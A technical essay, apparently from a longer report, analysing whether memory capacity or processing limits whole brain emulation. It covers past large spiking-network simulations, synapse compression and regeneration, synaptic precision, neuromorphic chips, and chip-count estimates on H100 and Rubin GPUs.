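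The 2014 NEST paper by Kunkel and colleagues is mostly about the memory that synapses take up and the time processors spend fetching them from scattered addresses. When Kunkel and colleagues shrank the stored synapses, the same network also ran faster, which they attributed to better use of the processors' small, fast caches. Zanichelli and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that interconnect bandwidth was a key bottleneck, though that isn't its main emphasis.

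Later changes to the program provide better evidence that the interconnect is the limit. The 2014 version sent every spike to every node, and each node discarded the spikes that had no target there, which took longer as the number of nodes grew. Jordan and colleagues changed the program to send each spike only to nodes where it had a target, and to use more threads on each node. On JUQUEEN, a German supercomputer, these changes cut the time to simulate one second of half a billion neurons from about 30 minutes to 5. Communication then took only a small part of the running time. The benchmark required fairly infrequent communication, though, because its shortest synaptic delay was 1.5 milliseconds and the nodes could wait that long between exchanges. With delays near 0.1 milliseconds, communication could take a much larger share of the running time.

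Adding nodes sped up a simulation of 1.15 million neurons, but only up to 8,192 nodes. The speed then levelled off at 16 seconds of computing for each simulated second, mainly because of the time the nodes spent exchanging messages. More hardware of the same kind wouldn't have brought this network to real time, however cheap it was.

In the Fudan simulations, communication and memory access together took most of the running time. Lu and colleagues tested this by simulating an artificial brain in which each small region connects to only two neighbouring regions. It ran much faster than the realistic layout with the same numbers of neurons, synapses and GPUs. To speed up the realistic layout, they placed strongly connected neurons on the same GPU, which cut traffic between the busiest pair of GPUs by up to about half. They also routed messages between groups of GPUs through a bridge GPU in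 each group.

The problem seems to lie more in the number of separate messages and the uneven load than in bandwidth, though, since every GPU has to wait for the slowest one at each step. In the full run, Lu and colleagues measured about 0.8 to 1.4 gigabytes per second of spike traffic between nodes, on links that could carry 25. A real-time run would put more load on the links, because the same spikes would have to get through in at most a 65th of the time.

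### Full memory and idle processors

These runs don't show that memory is the expensive part of an emulation, because the researchers chose the size of the network, and several chose it to fill the machine. Kunkel and colleagues call their method maximum-filling scaling. They predict the largest network that will fit on a given number of nodes, test sizes around the prediction, and run the largest that fits. They filled the machine because doing so used the least computing time for a problem of a given size, so the memory would have been full whatever its price.

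Speed is easier to sacrifice than size. A network that needs 10% more memory than the machine has won't run at all, unless it regenerates connections instead of storing them, while one that needs a thousand times more processing just takes longer. But if the goal is a whole human brain in real time, the 2014 run was further off in speed than in size. It had between a ninth and a ninetieth of a human brain's synapses and ran 2,482 times slower than real time, so someone could also cite it as evidence that processing is the limit.

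The K computer's processors were doing hardly any arithmetic. Kunkel and colleagues say that updating a neuron takes on the order of ten operations per step. With 1.86 billion neurons and 10,000 steps per second, running in real time would need about 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s for the neurons. Synapses would also receive about 5 × 10^13 spikes per second. Even at a generous 20 operations per spike, the total is around a tenth of the computer's peak speed. Faster arithmetic would have made little difference, because most of the work was looking things up in memory.

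The same rough count for the Fudan model gives about 7.6 × 10^15 FLOP/s in real time at an average firing rate of 7 Hz, or around 6% of the cluster's peak. The true share might be a little higher, because the model's neurons are somewhat more complicated than NEST's. In practice the processors were mostly idle too, with a GPU reaching only 0.15 of a possible 9 teraFLOP/s even in the busiest stage of the calculation. Lu and colleagues attribute this to the sparseness of the spikes, which scatters memory requests and also prevents the GPU from using its full memory bandwidth.

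If the buyer has to take memory and processors together, as accelerators, these runs support the view that memory capacity matters more than FLOP/s. The Fudan team needed all 14,012 GPUs to hold the model, while roughly a thousand running at peak speed could have supplied the arithmetic for real time. The runs don't show that memory would cost more than processors if the two were sold separately. None of these studies priced the parts, and the Fudan cluster also had 448 TB of ordinary DRAM, so the shortage was specifically of GPU memory. The runs also don't show that buying enough memory would bring real-time speed, since data movement was already slowing the machines down.

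All five runs in the table also used simple neurons with no internal compartments. The Roadmap's own figures gave the weakest support for processing as the limit in simulations of this type. *CORTEX* notes that Hodgkin-Huxley neurons need much more computation than simple ones. The Roadmap's stronger claim was about detailed electrophysiology, and no simulation at that level of detail has come near the size of a human brain.

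## The view that memory needs can be engineered down

The simulations described so far used from under 5 to 96 bytes per synapse, so memory needs depend partly on how programmers choose to store a synapse. Some researchers think they can reduce those needs much further. They could keep fewer bits for each synapse, let several copies of one emulation share data, or build chips that combine memory and processing. The largest savings come from storing no individual synapses at all, as Knight and Nowotny (2020) do in *Larger GPU-accelerated brain simulations with procedural connectivity*, but this method works only for brains that are made up rather than copied from real ones.

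### Regenerating synapses from a seed

Most large brain models generate their wiring at random instead of copying it from an individual brain. The modeller writes a rule, for example that each neuron in one population has a 1% chance of connecting to each neuron in another, and the program draws random numbers to decide which pairs connect. A formula produces these numbers, so the same starting value, or seed, always gives the same sequence. The program therefore doesn't need to store the connections. When a neuron fires, the program makes a seed from the neuron's identity, regenerates the list of its targets, connection strengths and delays, delivers the spike, and discards the list.

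Drawing a random number for every possible target would be slow. If a neuron has a million candidates and a 0.1% chance of connecting to each, the program would make a million draws to find about a thousand targets. A common shortcut is to draw the gap to the next target instead, which takes one draw per synapse. Even that takes a fair amount of computation on ordinary processors and GPUs because it involves a logarithm, according to *A differentiable brain simulator bridging brain simulation and brain-inspired computing* (2023).

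In October 2005, the mathematician Eugene Izhikevich used regeneration to run a model the size of a human brain, with 10^11 neurons and almost 10^15 synapses, on 27 processors. Storing the synapses at one byte each would have taken nearly 1,000 TB, or 37 TB per processor. By his own account, reposted as *Simulation of Large-Scale Brain Models*, one simulated second took 50 days, which is 4.3 million times slower than real time. The model also had no plasticity, according to *large brain simulations*, a summary of work by Izhikevich, Joseph Gally and Gerald Edelman. Knight told Bio-IT World (*Desktop PCs Supercharged to Rival Pricey Supercomputers*, 2021) that computers at the time of Izhikevich's simulation were too slow for regeneration to catch on.

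GPUs suit regeneration much better. Their processors spend much of a brain simulation waiting for data from memory, so they have time for the extra arithmetic. Knight and Nowotny simulated a model of the macaque visual cortex with 4.13 million neurons and 24.2 billion synapses on a single GPU. At four bytes each, the synaptic strengths alone would have taken 97 gigabytes, several times what a desktop GPU could hold. Their results matched those from a supercomputer, and the simulation ran up to 35% faster than an earlier run on more than 1,000 supercomputer nodes. At least for this model, regeneration removed the need for nearly all the memory without making the simulation slower than on the supercomputer.

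The University of Sussex announced in *Supercomputer in your bedroom* (Vowles, 2021) that a desktop PC could now simulate brains of "almost unlimited size". That is an exaggeration even for made-up brains, because the program still has to store the neurons. At only ten bytes each, 86 billion neurons take 860 gigabytes, about three times the memory of an Nvidia Blackwell Ultra GPU.

Feng, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *CerebroSim*, describe a simulation of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses on the LineShine supercomputer in Shenzhen. They tested two ways to save memory, using 144 nodes and a model of 0.78% of the brain. A more compact index, which leaves out neurons that have no targets on a given node, reduced memory use to 65% of the original. Regenerating the synapses as well reduced it to 21.8%, with a negligible effect on running time.

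It isn't clear from the paper whether the full-size run regenerated its synapses. That run needed at least 4,608 nodes, which together have about 2,650 TB of memory, or up to 27 bytes per synapse. If it did regenerate them, the saving at full size was much less impressive than in the small test.

### What a scanned brain can't regenerate

Generating wiring from a seed doesn't work for emulation, which Sandberg and Bostrom say requires a database of all the necessary low-level information about a particular brain. Development and experience determined that brain's wiring, so a seed could reproduce it only by chance. Searching for such a seed is hopeless, because a 64-bit seed can select one of only about 10^19 wirings, while the number of possible wirings for a human brain has more than 10^14 digits.

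Regeneration could still be useful for a less ambitious goal. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish a mind emulation, which is detailed enough to produce the effects of a mind, from a person emulation, which reproduces a particular mind. A brain with statistically typical wiring might conceivably achieve the first, but it would not reproduce a particular person or have the memories held in a scanned person's synapses.

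*CerebroSim* uses real brain scans only to set the statistics. Feng and colleagues divided the brain into about 20,000 small volumes, estimated the number of neurons in each from the amount of grey matter, and used diffusion imaging to set the chance of a connection between any two volumes. They drew the connection strengths and delays from bell curves. For an emulation with individually scanned synapses, only the compact index would still help, and it saves 35% of the memory, compared with 78% for both methods together.

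A compromise would be to use a wiring rule as a first guess and store corrections to it. How much this saves depends on how well the rule predicts individual connections. Suppose it narrows a neuron's possible targets to a group of candidates, each with probability p of being a real target. Recording which ones are real then takes at least

bits per synapse ≈ log2(1 ÷ p) + 1.44

when p is small. A rule with p of 0.1% leaves about 11 bits per synapse to store, and one with p of 1% leaves about 8. Even a rule whose candidates were right half the time would leave 2 bits. Nobody has a rule anywhere near that good for the whole brain, and a person's individual strengths would still need storing too. So a statistical rule can make the wiring data perhaps a few times smaller, but it can't make them disappear as they do for a made-up brain.

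Learning causes the same problem, because once a synapse's strength changes, it no longer matches the one the seed produces. Feng and colleagues therefore apply regeneration only to static synapses. They left plasticity out of the model for a different reason. They thought the biological evidence was too limited to set its parameters across the whole brain.

### How many bits a strength needs

Programs often store a synapse's strength as a 32-bit or 64-bit number, which is probably far more precise than a real synapse. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest in a footnote that an emulation could be practically indistinguishable from the original if its errors were smaller than the brain's own noise. The number of bits needed would then depend on how precisely the brain sets its synapses.

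Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) found a way to measure this in *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*. Many synapses sit on spines, small bumps on a neuron's branches, and a larger spine head generally means a stronger synapse. Sometimes the same incoming fibre forms two synapses on the same branch. Both synapses have had the same history of activity, so they should be the same size if learning were perfectly precise.

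The main sample was a 6 by 6 by 5 micrometre block of rat hippocampus, which contained 287 complete spines. It had ten usable pairs of this kind, and Bartol and colleagues added seven from two other rats. The spine heads in a pair were nearly identical, typically varying by about 8% of their average volume. Across the whole sample, the largest head was about 60 times the size of the smallest. Dividing that range into steps that an observer could tell apart 69% of the time gave 26 sizes, or 4.7 bits. A stricter threshold of 76% gave 23 sizes, or 4.5 bits.

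This is a small sample from one part of the hippocampus, but later estimates aren't wildly different:

- Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2024), in *Synaptic Information Storage Capacity Measured With Information Theory*, reanalysed the main block. They used only its ten pairs, which varied by 12%, but a wider range of spine sizes. They got 24 sizes, give or take about 5, and between 4.1 and 4.6 bits.
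- *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* uses another method and gives 1.9 to 3.4 bits per spine across several mammals, with 2.7 to 2.8 bits for spine volume in the rat hippocampus.
- The amount also varies between regions of the hippocampus and after a synapse has been strengthened, as Samavat, Bartol and colleagues (2022) report in *Regional and LTP-Dependent Variation of Synaptic Information Storage Capacity in Rat Hippocampus*.

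Five bits therefore seem enough to record a synapse's strength at the moment of the scan. This would shrink the seven-byte synapse mentioned earlier (four bytes for strength, one for delay and two for the target) by nearly half, to about 3.6 bytes.

A running emulation needs more than that, because the size of a spine reflects only part of the synapse's state. Samavat and colleagues list several factors in synaptic strength, including the chance of releasing transmitter, the number of receptors, and how much the response grows or fades during a burst of spikes. Two synapses of the same size can be in different states a few milliseconds after a spike, and the program has to track that difference if it matters.

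Learning also needs finer steps than 26 levels provide. Synapses often fail to release transmitter, and Bartol and colleagues calculated that a synapse would therefore have to average over roughly 150 to 1,300 spikes to reach the precision they measured. At one spike per second, that takes between 2 and 22 minutes. A single spike therefore probably changes the strength by much less than one step. A program with only 26 levels would round nearly every change to zero, and the emulation would stop learning. The program could avoid this by rounding up or down at random, so that small changes add up correctly on average. It could also keep a running total for each synapse, but the total would take up some of the bits saved.

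### How many bits an address needs

Once a synapse's strength is reduced to five bits, most of the remaining data is wiring, because a full 37-bit address is more than seven times as large. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* makes the same comparison, giving a synapse's maximum information as log2 of the number of possible strengths plus, if the synapse can move, log2 of the number of possible targets.

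A program can shrink the address considerably without losing any of the wiring. The order in which it lists a neuron's targets doesn't matter, so it can sort them by number and store only the gap from each target to the next. It can also number neurons by location, which makes most of the gaps between nearby targets small. The formula for p gives the minimum size in each case. Here it is for a neuron with 10,000 synapses:

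| How the program stores the targets | Bits per address |
|---|---|
| Full address for each | 37 |
| Sorted list, targets anywhere in the brain | 25 |
| Sorted list, half the targets among the nearest million neurons | 17 |
| The same, with the other half confined to 100 million neurons | 12 |

The last two rows use round numbers chosen for illustration. About half of a cortical neuron's inputs come from nearby, but the distant ones vary a lot in how tightly they cluster. With 1,000 synapses per neuron, the targets are more thinly spread, and the four rows are 37, 28, 21 and 16 bits.

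Adding 4.7 bits for strength to the last two rows gives roughly 2 to 3 bytes per synapse, or about 2,100 to 2,800 TB for 10^15 synapses and 250 to 320 TB for 10^14. At seven bytes per synapse, the totals are 7,000 and 700 TB. The lower figures are minimums for a static snapshot. They exclude delays and anything that changes during a run, and practical codes need slightly more space.

Parts of this are already in use, such as NEST's two-byte targets. Lu and colleagues used relative numbering in the Fudan model, which probably helps explain how they fitted a synapse into so little GPU memory. Some simulators also use more memory than they need. *Multi-GPU SNN Simulation with Static Load Balancing* (2021) reports that two GPU simulators, BSim and NeuronGPU, took twice as much memory as a third, Spice, to record where a synapse leads.

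Compression makes the program do more work. It has to read a list of gaps from the start, though this hardly matters when a spike has to reach every target anyway. Learning is harder to handle, because many learning rules adjust a synapse when the receiving neuron fires. The program then has to find that neuron's inputs, which are scattered across thousands of other neurons' lists. It may need a second index for this, which could take up as much memory as the compression saved. Adding a new synapse also means making room in a tightly packed list.

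### Sharing the wiring between copies

If somebody runs several copies of the same emulation on one machine, they can all read the same wiring. Knight and Nowotny's simulator, GeNN, can already run several copies of a model at once, though its purpose is to keep the GPU busy. The memory for each copy is then

bytes per synapse = fixed bytes ÷ number of copies + changing bytes

In the seven-byte synapse, the target and delay take three bytes and are more or less fixed, while the strength takes four and changes with learning. If ten copies of an emulation shared the targets and delays, each copy would need 4.3 bytes per synapse. With a thousand copies, each would need just over 4, and sharing can save at most 43% however many copies there are. Storing strengths in five bits would let sharing save a much larger fraction of the memory, since each of ten copies would need only 0.9 bytes per synapse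 instead of 3.6. Each copy would need more than that if learning needed extra bits.

If the copies didn't learn, they could share the strengths too, and ten copies would need 0.7 bytes each plus whatever short-term variables the model uses. But they could never form long-term memories. That might be fine for emulations that are erased after an hour's work, but not for ones meant to go on living.

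A compromise is to start all the copies with the same strengths and store only the changes. With one bit per synapse to mark whether a copy has changed it, and 32 bits for each new strength, a copy that had changed 10% of its synapses would need 4.2 bits per synapse instead of 32. This saves much memory only while few synapses have changed. If the learning rule slightly changes a strength every time a spike arrives, and neurons fire about once a second, most strengths could differ between copies within minutes. Ignoring the smallest changes would slow this divergence but could lose some of the learning. Synapses also appear and disappear over longer periods, so the shared list of targets slowly goes out of date too.

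Sharing also does little for memory bandwidth. Copies that see and think different things fire different neurons, so each has to read different parts of the shared wiring from memory. The first copy also still needs all of the wiring, which matters more for a cost projection. Sharing could make a hundred emulations much cheaper than a hundred times the price of one, but it doesn't make the first one affordable any sooner.

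### Neuromorphic and in-memory chips

Neuromorphic chips have circuits or small processors that act as neurons, usually placed beside the memory for their synapses. In-memory designs do arithmetic in the memory itself. They can, for example, store a synapse's strength as the conductance of a memory cell, so that the current through the cell equals the input voltage multiplied by that strength. Both designs move very little data, which addresses the bottleneck that left GPUs idle in the Fudan simulation.

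On-chip memory is fast, but it stores far fewer bits in a given area than DRAM does. Knight and Nowotny point out that chip designers have therefore had to reduce either the precision of synaptic strengths or the number of synapses per neuron, in some cases to only 256. IBM's TrueNorth chip has this limit, whereas a human cortical neuron has thousands of synapses.

Most of these systems are research machines with no list price, so a cost per synapse is hard to come by. Published capacities at least give a sense of how many chips somebody would have to buy:

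| Hardware | Capacity | Needed for 10^14 synapses |
|---|---|---|
| TrueNorth | 256 million synapses per chip | about 390,000 chips |
| A 28-nanometre learning chip by Frenkel and colleagues | 64,000 synapses in 0.086 mm² | about 134 m² of silicon, or 1,900 standard wafers |
| Early SpiNNaker prototypes | 50,000 synapses per processor | 2 billion processors |

The SpiNNaker row comes from *Real-Time Million-Synapse Simulation of Rat Barrel Cortex*, in which Sharp, Petersen and Furber simulated 50,000 neurons and 50 million synapses on about a thousand low-power processors. The row reflects how much those processors could simulate in real time, which may have little to do with how much memory they had. For 10^15 synapses, all the figures in the last column are ten times larger.

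These are old designs, and newer ones would fit more into the same area. But ordinary memory is hard to outperform. At seven bytes per synapse, 10^14 synapses would fit in about 350,000 DRAM chips of two gigabytes each, which are mass-produced and far smaller than a TrueNorth chip. They would also store synaptic strengths more precisely.

Many neuromorphic and in-memory designs arrange their synapses in a crossbar, a grid with a cell for every possible pair of input and output neurons. A cell's position shows where the synapse leads, so the crossbar needs no addresses, but it does need cells for the pairs that don't connect. If 10% of the pairs in a block connect, each synapse takes up ten cells, or 50 bits with five-bit cells, whereas a sorted list would take about 10 bits per synapse. Even nearby neurons in a brain mostly don't connect to each other, so a crossbar is faster than a list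 but uses more memory.

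## Which fidelity levels are short of memory and which of processing

*The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, the announcement of the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, ranks memory capacity above raw processing power as a bottleneck for mammalian-scale simulations in general, while Sandberg and Bostrom rank processing first. Both can be right because the main bottleneck depends on how detailed the model is. A simple ratio shows roughly the level of detail at which it changes.

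### The ratio test

Suppose a model needs M bytes of memory and F FLOP/s, and one chip supplies m bytes and f FLOP/s. The buyer needs M ÷ m chips to hold the model and F ÷ f chips to run it in real time. Memory is the limit when M ÷ m is larger than F ÷ f, which is the same as

M ÷ F > m ÷ f

The memory a model needs can be divided by the processing it needs, and the memory a machine has by the processing it has, to give two ratios in bytes per FLOP/s. Memory is the limit when the model's ratio is higher than the machine's, and processing is the limit when it is lower. Dividing the model's ratio by the machine's gives the size of the imbalance. If the model's ratio is ten times the machine's, holding the model in memory takes ten times as many chips as doing its processing.

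When synapses account for nearly all the storage and nearly all the work, their number cancels out:

model's ratio = bytes per synapse ÷ (operations per update × updates per second)

A mouse brain and a human brain modelled in the same way need about the same ratio of memory to processing. Whether a human brain has 10^14 or 10^15 synapses changes the number of chips needed tenfold, but not which resource runs out first.

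The machine's ratio depends on which speed one takes from the data sheet. NVIDIA lists its H100, a GPU widely used for AI, at 1,979 teraFLOP/s for 16-bit numbers, but that figure assumes that the chip can skip half the arithmetic because half the numbers are zero. The ordinary figure is 989, according to Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 Specs*, a guide from a company that rents out GPUs. Even this speed is only available on tensor cores, circuits that multiply large blocks of numbers together. General-purpose cores are much slower. Here are the H100 and its 2026 successor, the Rubin GPU, using NVIDIA's specifications for the newer chip:

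| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
| Memory (GB) | 80 | 288 |
| 16-bit speed, tensor cores (teraFLOP/s) | 989 | 4,000 |
| 32-bit speed, general cores (teraFLOP/s) | 67 | 130 |
| Bytes per FLOP/s, 16-bit | 0.00008 | 0.00007 |
| Bytes per FLOP/s, 32-bit | 0.0012 | 0.0022 |

Between these two chips, memory roughly kept pace with 16-bit speed and grew almost twice as fast as 32-bit speed, so the long fall in memory per unit of processing seen on supercomputers did not continue.

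### The Roadmap's levels on these chips

The next table applies the test to Sandberg and Bostrom's printed requirements, using 16-bit peak speeds and rounding the H100 to 10^15 FLOP/s:

| Level | Bytes per FLOP/s | H100s for memory | H100s for processing | Rubins for memory | Rubins for processing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3. Neuron populations | 0.05 | 625 | 1 | 174 | 1 |
| 4. Spiking network | 0.008 | 100,000 | 1,000 | 28,000 | 250 |
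| 5. Electrophysiology | 10^-6 | 125,000 | 10 million | 35,000 | 2.5 million |
| 6. Metabolites | 10^-7 | 12.5 million | 10 billion | 3.5 million | 2.5 billion |
| 7. Proteins | 10^-7 | 125 million | 100 billion | 35 million | 25 billion |

On these figures, the scarce resource changes from memory to processing between levels 4 and 5. A spiking network (level 4) needs a hundred times as many H100s for memory as for processing, while electrophysiology (level 5) needs eighty times as many for processing as for memory. Processing is even scarcer at more detailed levels. The ratio of H100s needed for memory to those needed for processing is about 10^-9 for the positions of protein complexes (level 9) and about 3 × 10^-17 for individual molecules (level 10).

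Correcting the Roadmap's arithmetic narrows both margins. For electrophysiology, the printed total is ten times too high unless the thousand operations for each compartment are per time step. They are probably per millisecond, because elsewhere Sandberg and Bostrom give Izhikevich's count of 1,200 operations per simulated millisecond for a Hodgkin-Huxley neuron and say that each compartment should need about as many. That makes the total about 10^21 FLOP/s and the ratio 10^-5.

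Another estimate in their appendix supports this. It supposes 10^11 neurons with 10,000 Hodgkin-Huxley compartments each and 14 bytes per compartment. Multiplied out, that is 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP/s and 14,000 TB, which again gives a ratio of about 10^-5. (The appendix prints 1.2 × 10^18 FLOP/s and 1.12 × 10^28 bits. The processing figure is a thousand times too low, and the memory figure is too high by a factor of 10^11.)

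With the lower total, electrophysiology needs a million H100s for processing, eight times as many as for memory. Storing each variable in several bytes instead of one could by itself eliminate that margin, but a program that needs 32-bit variables probably also needs 32-bit arithmetic. Memory would then take 500,000 chips and processing about 15 million, thirty times as many.

For a spiking network, the correction instead lowers the ratio of memory to processing, because the Roadmap's own factors give 10^19 FLOP/s, not 10^18. The new ratio, 0.0008, is still ten times the H100's at 16 bits but below the H100's at 32 bits, so the result for spiking networks needs a closer look.

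### How firm the result is for spiking networks

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a LessWrong post, has an appendix of rough hardware estimates written mostly by Claude, an AI model. The appendix argues that brain simulations can't use tensor cores, because those need dense blocks of numbers and a brain's connections are sparse and irregular. This holds for the usual way of simulating synapses, so the 32-bit speed of 67 teraFLOP/s is a better guide than the tensor-core speed of 989 teraFLOP/s.

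The table below starts from the published requirement for a spiking network and changes one assumption at a time. Each row keeps the changes in the rows above it.

| Assumption changed | H100s for memory | H100s for processing |
|---|---|---|
| None (printed total, 16-bit peak speed) | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| Requirement recalculated as 10^19 FLOP/s | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 32-bit arithmetic on general cores | 100,000 | 150,000 |
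| 32 bytes per synapse instead of 8 | 400,000 | 150,000 |
| Event-driven synapses, one spike per second | 400,000 | 1,500 |
| A tenth of peak speed | 400,000 | 15,000 |
| 10^14 synapses instead of 10^15 | 40,000 | 1,500 |

Processing is the limit in only one row, where it needs nearly the same number of chips as memory. On Rubin chips, processing in that row would need almost three times as many chips as memory. A shorter time step would also make processing more likely to be the limit. The Roadmap's spiking network updates every millisecond, but many simulations use a tenth of a millisecond. If a program updated every synapse that often, processing would need 1.5 million chips in the row with 32-byte synapses, nearly four times as many as memory.

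Event-driven updating makes the largest difference, and many synapse models allow it because their variables decay exponentially between spikes. The program can wait until the next spike arrives and then calculate their current values. The appendix to the LessWrong post puts an ordinary step of such a synapse at about 8 operations and one of these catch-up calculations at 90 to 100. At 10,000 steps a second, the ordinary method takes about 80,000 operations a second per synapse. With one spike a second, the event-driven method takes about 100, which is 800 times fewer.

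Sandberg and Bostrom's text implies a smaller processing requirement than their table does. In their formula for time-driven simulation, the program updates each neuron at every step but processes a synapse only when a spike passes through it. With 10^11 neurons, 10,000 synapses per neuron, one spike per neuron per second and steps of a tenth of a millisecond, the program performs 10^15 neuron updates and 10^15 spike deliveries per second. At ten operations each, the total is 2 × 10^16 FLOP/s, a fiftieth of the figure in the table. The memory requirement doesn't change, so memory is the limit at this level by a wide margin. Even three bytes per synapse, close to the minimum for a compressed static snapshot, would fill the memory of 37,500 H100s.

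Simulating learning could take away much of the saving. Most learning rules add little work, because they depend on pairs of spikes or on slow changes that the program can update once a second. But some depend on the calcium level inside each synapse, which changes continuously and can't always be calculated with a simple formula between spikes. If each calcium update took ten operations and the program made a thousand updates a second, 10^15 synapses would again need 10^19 FLOP/s, or 150,000 H100s at peak speed. With 32-byte synapses, memory would still be the limit at peak speed, but processing would be the limit at a tenth of that speed. A hundred updates a second would need only 15,000 chips at peak. The choice of hardware therefore depends partly on how closely the program has to follow calcium, which is a question about biology.

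### Between point neurons and ten thousand compartments

The five-compartment model by Zanichelli and colleagues falls between two adjacent levels in the Roadmap's table, neurons with no shape and neurons with about ten thousand compartments. Whether this model is short of memory or of processing can easily change with how its requirements are counted. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* uses their figures for 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses, updated every tenth of a millisecond. The synapses account for 98% of the 1.4 × 10^19 FLOP/s and, at 16 bytes each, take 2,700 TB of memory.

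| Five-compartment human model | H100s for memory | H100s for processing |
|---|---|---|
| Time-stepped, 16-bit tensor-core peak | 34,000 | 14,000 |
| Time-stepped, 32-bit general cores | 34,000 | 209,000 |
| Event-driven, 16-bit general cores, with long-term learning | about 40,000 | about 10,000 |

On tensor cores, which the model probably can't use, memory looks like the limit. On general cores the same model needs six times as many chips for processing as for memory. With event-driven synapses, memory becomes the limit again, even though learning roughly doubles the bytes per synapse before the move to 16-bit numbers saves some of them. (The appendix gives 5,000 chips for processing in the last case, but it seems to count the benefit of 16-bit arithmetic twice. Counting it once gives about 10,000, which doesn't change the order.)

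A machine bought for its memory has spare processing power, and the emulation could use some of it to run faster. The post's central estimate of 20,000 H100s assumes that the program can delete many of the weakest synapses, an approach nobody has validated for this kind of simulation. Each chip would hold about 4.3 million neurons and take 11 of the 100 microseconds available in each step to update them. The author therefore thinks the emulation might run at up to five times human speed, with the rest of each shortened step going to spikes and communication.

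Adding compartments uses up that spare capacity. Once the synapses are event-driven, they need little processing, and most of the work is updating the neurons themselves, which still happens at every step. The number of compartments per neuron at which processing becomes the limit is roughly

(bytes per synapse × synapses per neuron) ÷ (machine's ratio × FLOP/s per compartment)

The appendix's figures give about 690,000 FLOP/s per compartment and 2,000 synapses per neuron. At 32 bytes per synapse and with 32-bit arithmetic, an H100 is short of memory below about 77 compartments per neuron and short of processing above that. On a Rubin, the threshold is about 42. Both thresholds halve at 16 bytes per synapse. If the brain has 10^15 synapses, each neuron has about six times as many, and the H100 threshold at 32 bytes per synapse rises to about 450.

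These figures assume peak speed, and the threshold falls in proportion to the speed a program achieves. At a tenth of peak, it drops from 77 compartments to about 8. A five-compartment model is then close to the threshold, while a model with hundreds of compartments is far above it and limited by processing, unless the neurons have very many synapses.

### Peak speed and running speed

Real simulations often run at far less than a tenth of peak speed. Sandberg and Bostrom describe two runs on IBM's Blue Gene supercomputers from the mid-2000s, one short of processing by this test and the other short of memory. The first simulated 22 million neurons, with six compartments each, and 11 billion synapses. On hardware rated at 11.5 teraFLOP/s, it took 5,942 seconds to simulate one second. Running it in real time would have needed about 6 million FLOP/s of rated speed per synapse. If each synapse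 took 16 bytes, the model's ratio was about 3 × 10^-6 bytes per FLOP/s, hundreds of times below the H100's ratio at 32-bit precision.

The other run had 8 million simple neurons, each with 6,300 synapses that could learn. On 4,096 processors, it ran only ten times slower than real time. That is roughly 1,100 to 2,300 FLOP/s per synapse, if the processors had about the same rated speed as those in the first run. At 16 bytes per synapse, the model needs about 0.01 bytes of memory per FLOP/s, well above the H100's ratio. The comparison is rough because the processors were older, but the two models differ by a factor of several thousand, far more than the likely error.

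The six-compartment run needed about seventy times the speed that a count of its operations would suggest. The shortfall was similar in the Fudan simulation, whose GPUs reached under 2% of their peak speed in the busiest stage. When processors run this far below their peak, the test based on peak figures overstates what they can do. But much of the lost time is spent waiting for data, so a buyer who adds chips to make up for it is in effect paying for bandwidth.

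Slower emulations are more likely to be limited by memory, because they need fewer FLOP/s but just as much memory. If real-time emulation at the electrophysiology level takes 10^21 FLOP/s, the lower total, memory becomes the limit on H100s at about an eighth of real time with 16-bit peak speed, or about 1/120 with 32-bit arithmetic. Memory can therefore be the limit even for quite detailed models if researchers accept runs hundreds of times slower than real time, though an emulation that slow would be unsuitable for conversation.

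### Which level is enough

Levels 4 to 6, which most participants at the Oxford workshop chose, include some levels that are short of memory and some that are short of processing. Of the others, two were more optimistic about coarser models, and two thought that some elements at level 8 or 9 might be necessary at first. Fiala thought that a full account of ion channels, chemical signals and unreliable synapses would probably require level 6 or finer.

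Some evidence supports using simple neuron models. In Izhikevich's comparison, his own two-variable model reproduces 21 features of biological neurons at 13 operations per millisecond, while the Hodgkin-Huxley equations reproduce 19 features at 1,200. This shows that a model that needs little computation can imitate many firing patterns of a single cell, but not that a network of such cells would behave like the original. According to a 2006 review cited by Sandberg and Bostrom, models with a few compartments could do most of the computing known to matter for particular tasks, with nonlinear processing in the branches as a possible exception. If that is right, an emulation with event-driven synapses would be limited by memory rather than processing.

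*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* suggests that learning may need more detail than moment-to-moment signalling does. People who lose a large amount of brain tissue can often still think and speak, while small chemical changes from drugs, genes or lack of sleep affect how people learn. The evidence from injuries is weak, because a brain could manage without some of its neurons even if each neuron were complicated. But if learning does need more detail, an emulation might combine fairly simple neurons with complicated synapses, and it would need a lot of memory relative to its processing.

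Slow chemistry could also narrow the gap between processing and memory at level 6. The Roadmap has every metabolite updated 10,000 times a second, but some chemical changes take minutes or hours. Updating all the metabolites just once a second would cut the processing they need from 10^25 to 10^21 FLOP/s. The voltages in 10^16 compartments would still need about 10^22 FLOP/s, or some 10 million H100s at 16-bit peak speed, against 12.5 million for memory. This is the most favourable case for treating memory as the limit, since some of the chemistry is fast and would need more frequent updates. With 32-bit arithmetic on general cores, processing would again be the limit by more than ten to one.

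Memory, rather than processing, is therefore the limit for spiking networks with event-driven synapses, and probably for neurons with up to a few dozen compartments if the software is efficient. Processing is the limit for a real-time emulation with thousands of compartments per neuron. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that the earliest emulations may need finer detail than later ones, because researchers won't yet know what they can safely leave out. In that case, processing could limit the first emulation, and memory would become the limit only after researchers had learned to simplify the model.

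## Whether synaptic state needs high-bandwidth memory

A spiking network with event-driven synapses would fill a GPU's memory and leave most of its processors idle. That memory is all HBM, which is faster and more expensive than ordinary DRAM or flash. If DRAM or flash could deliver the synaptic state in time, a buyer could get the same capacity with fewer accelerators. Whether that works depends on how often the program reads each synapse, and the saving depends on how much more HBM costs than the alternative.

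### Why HBM costs more to make

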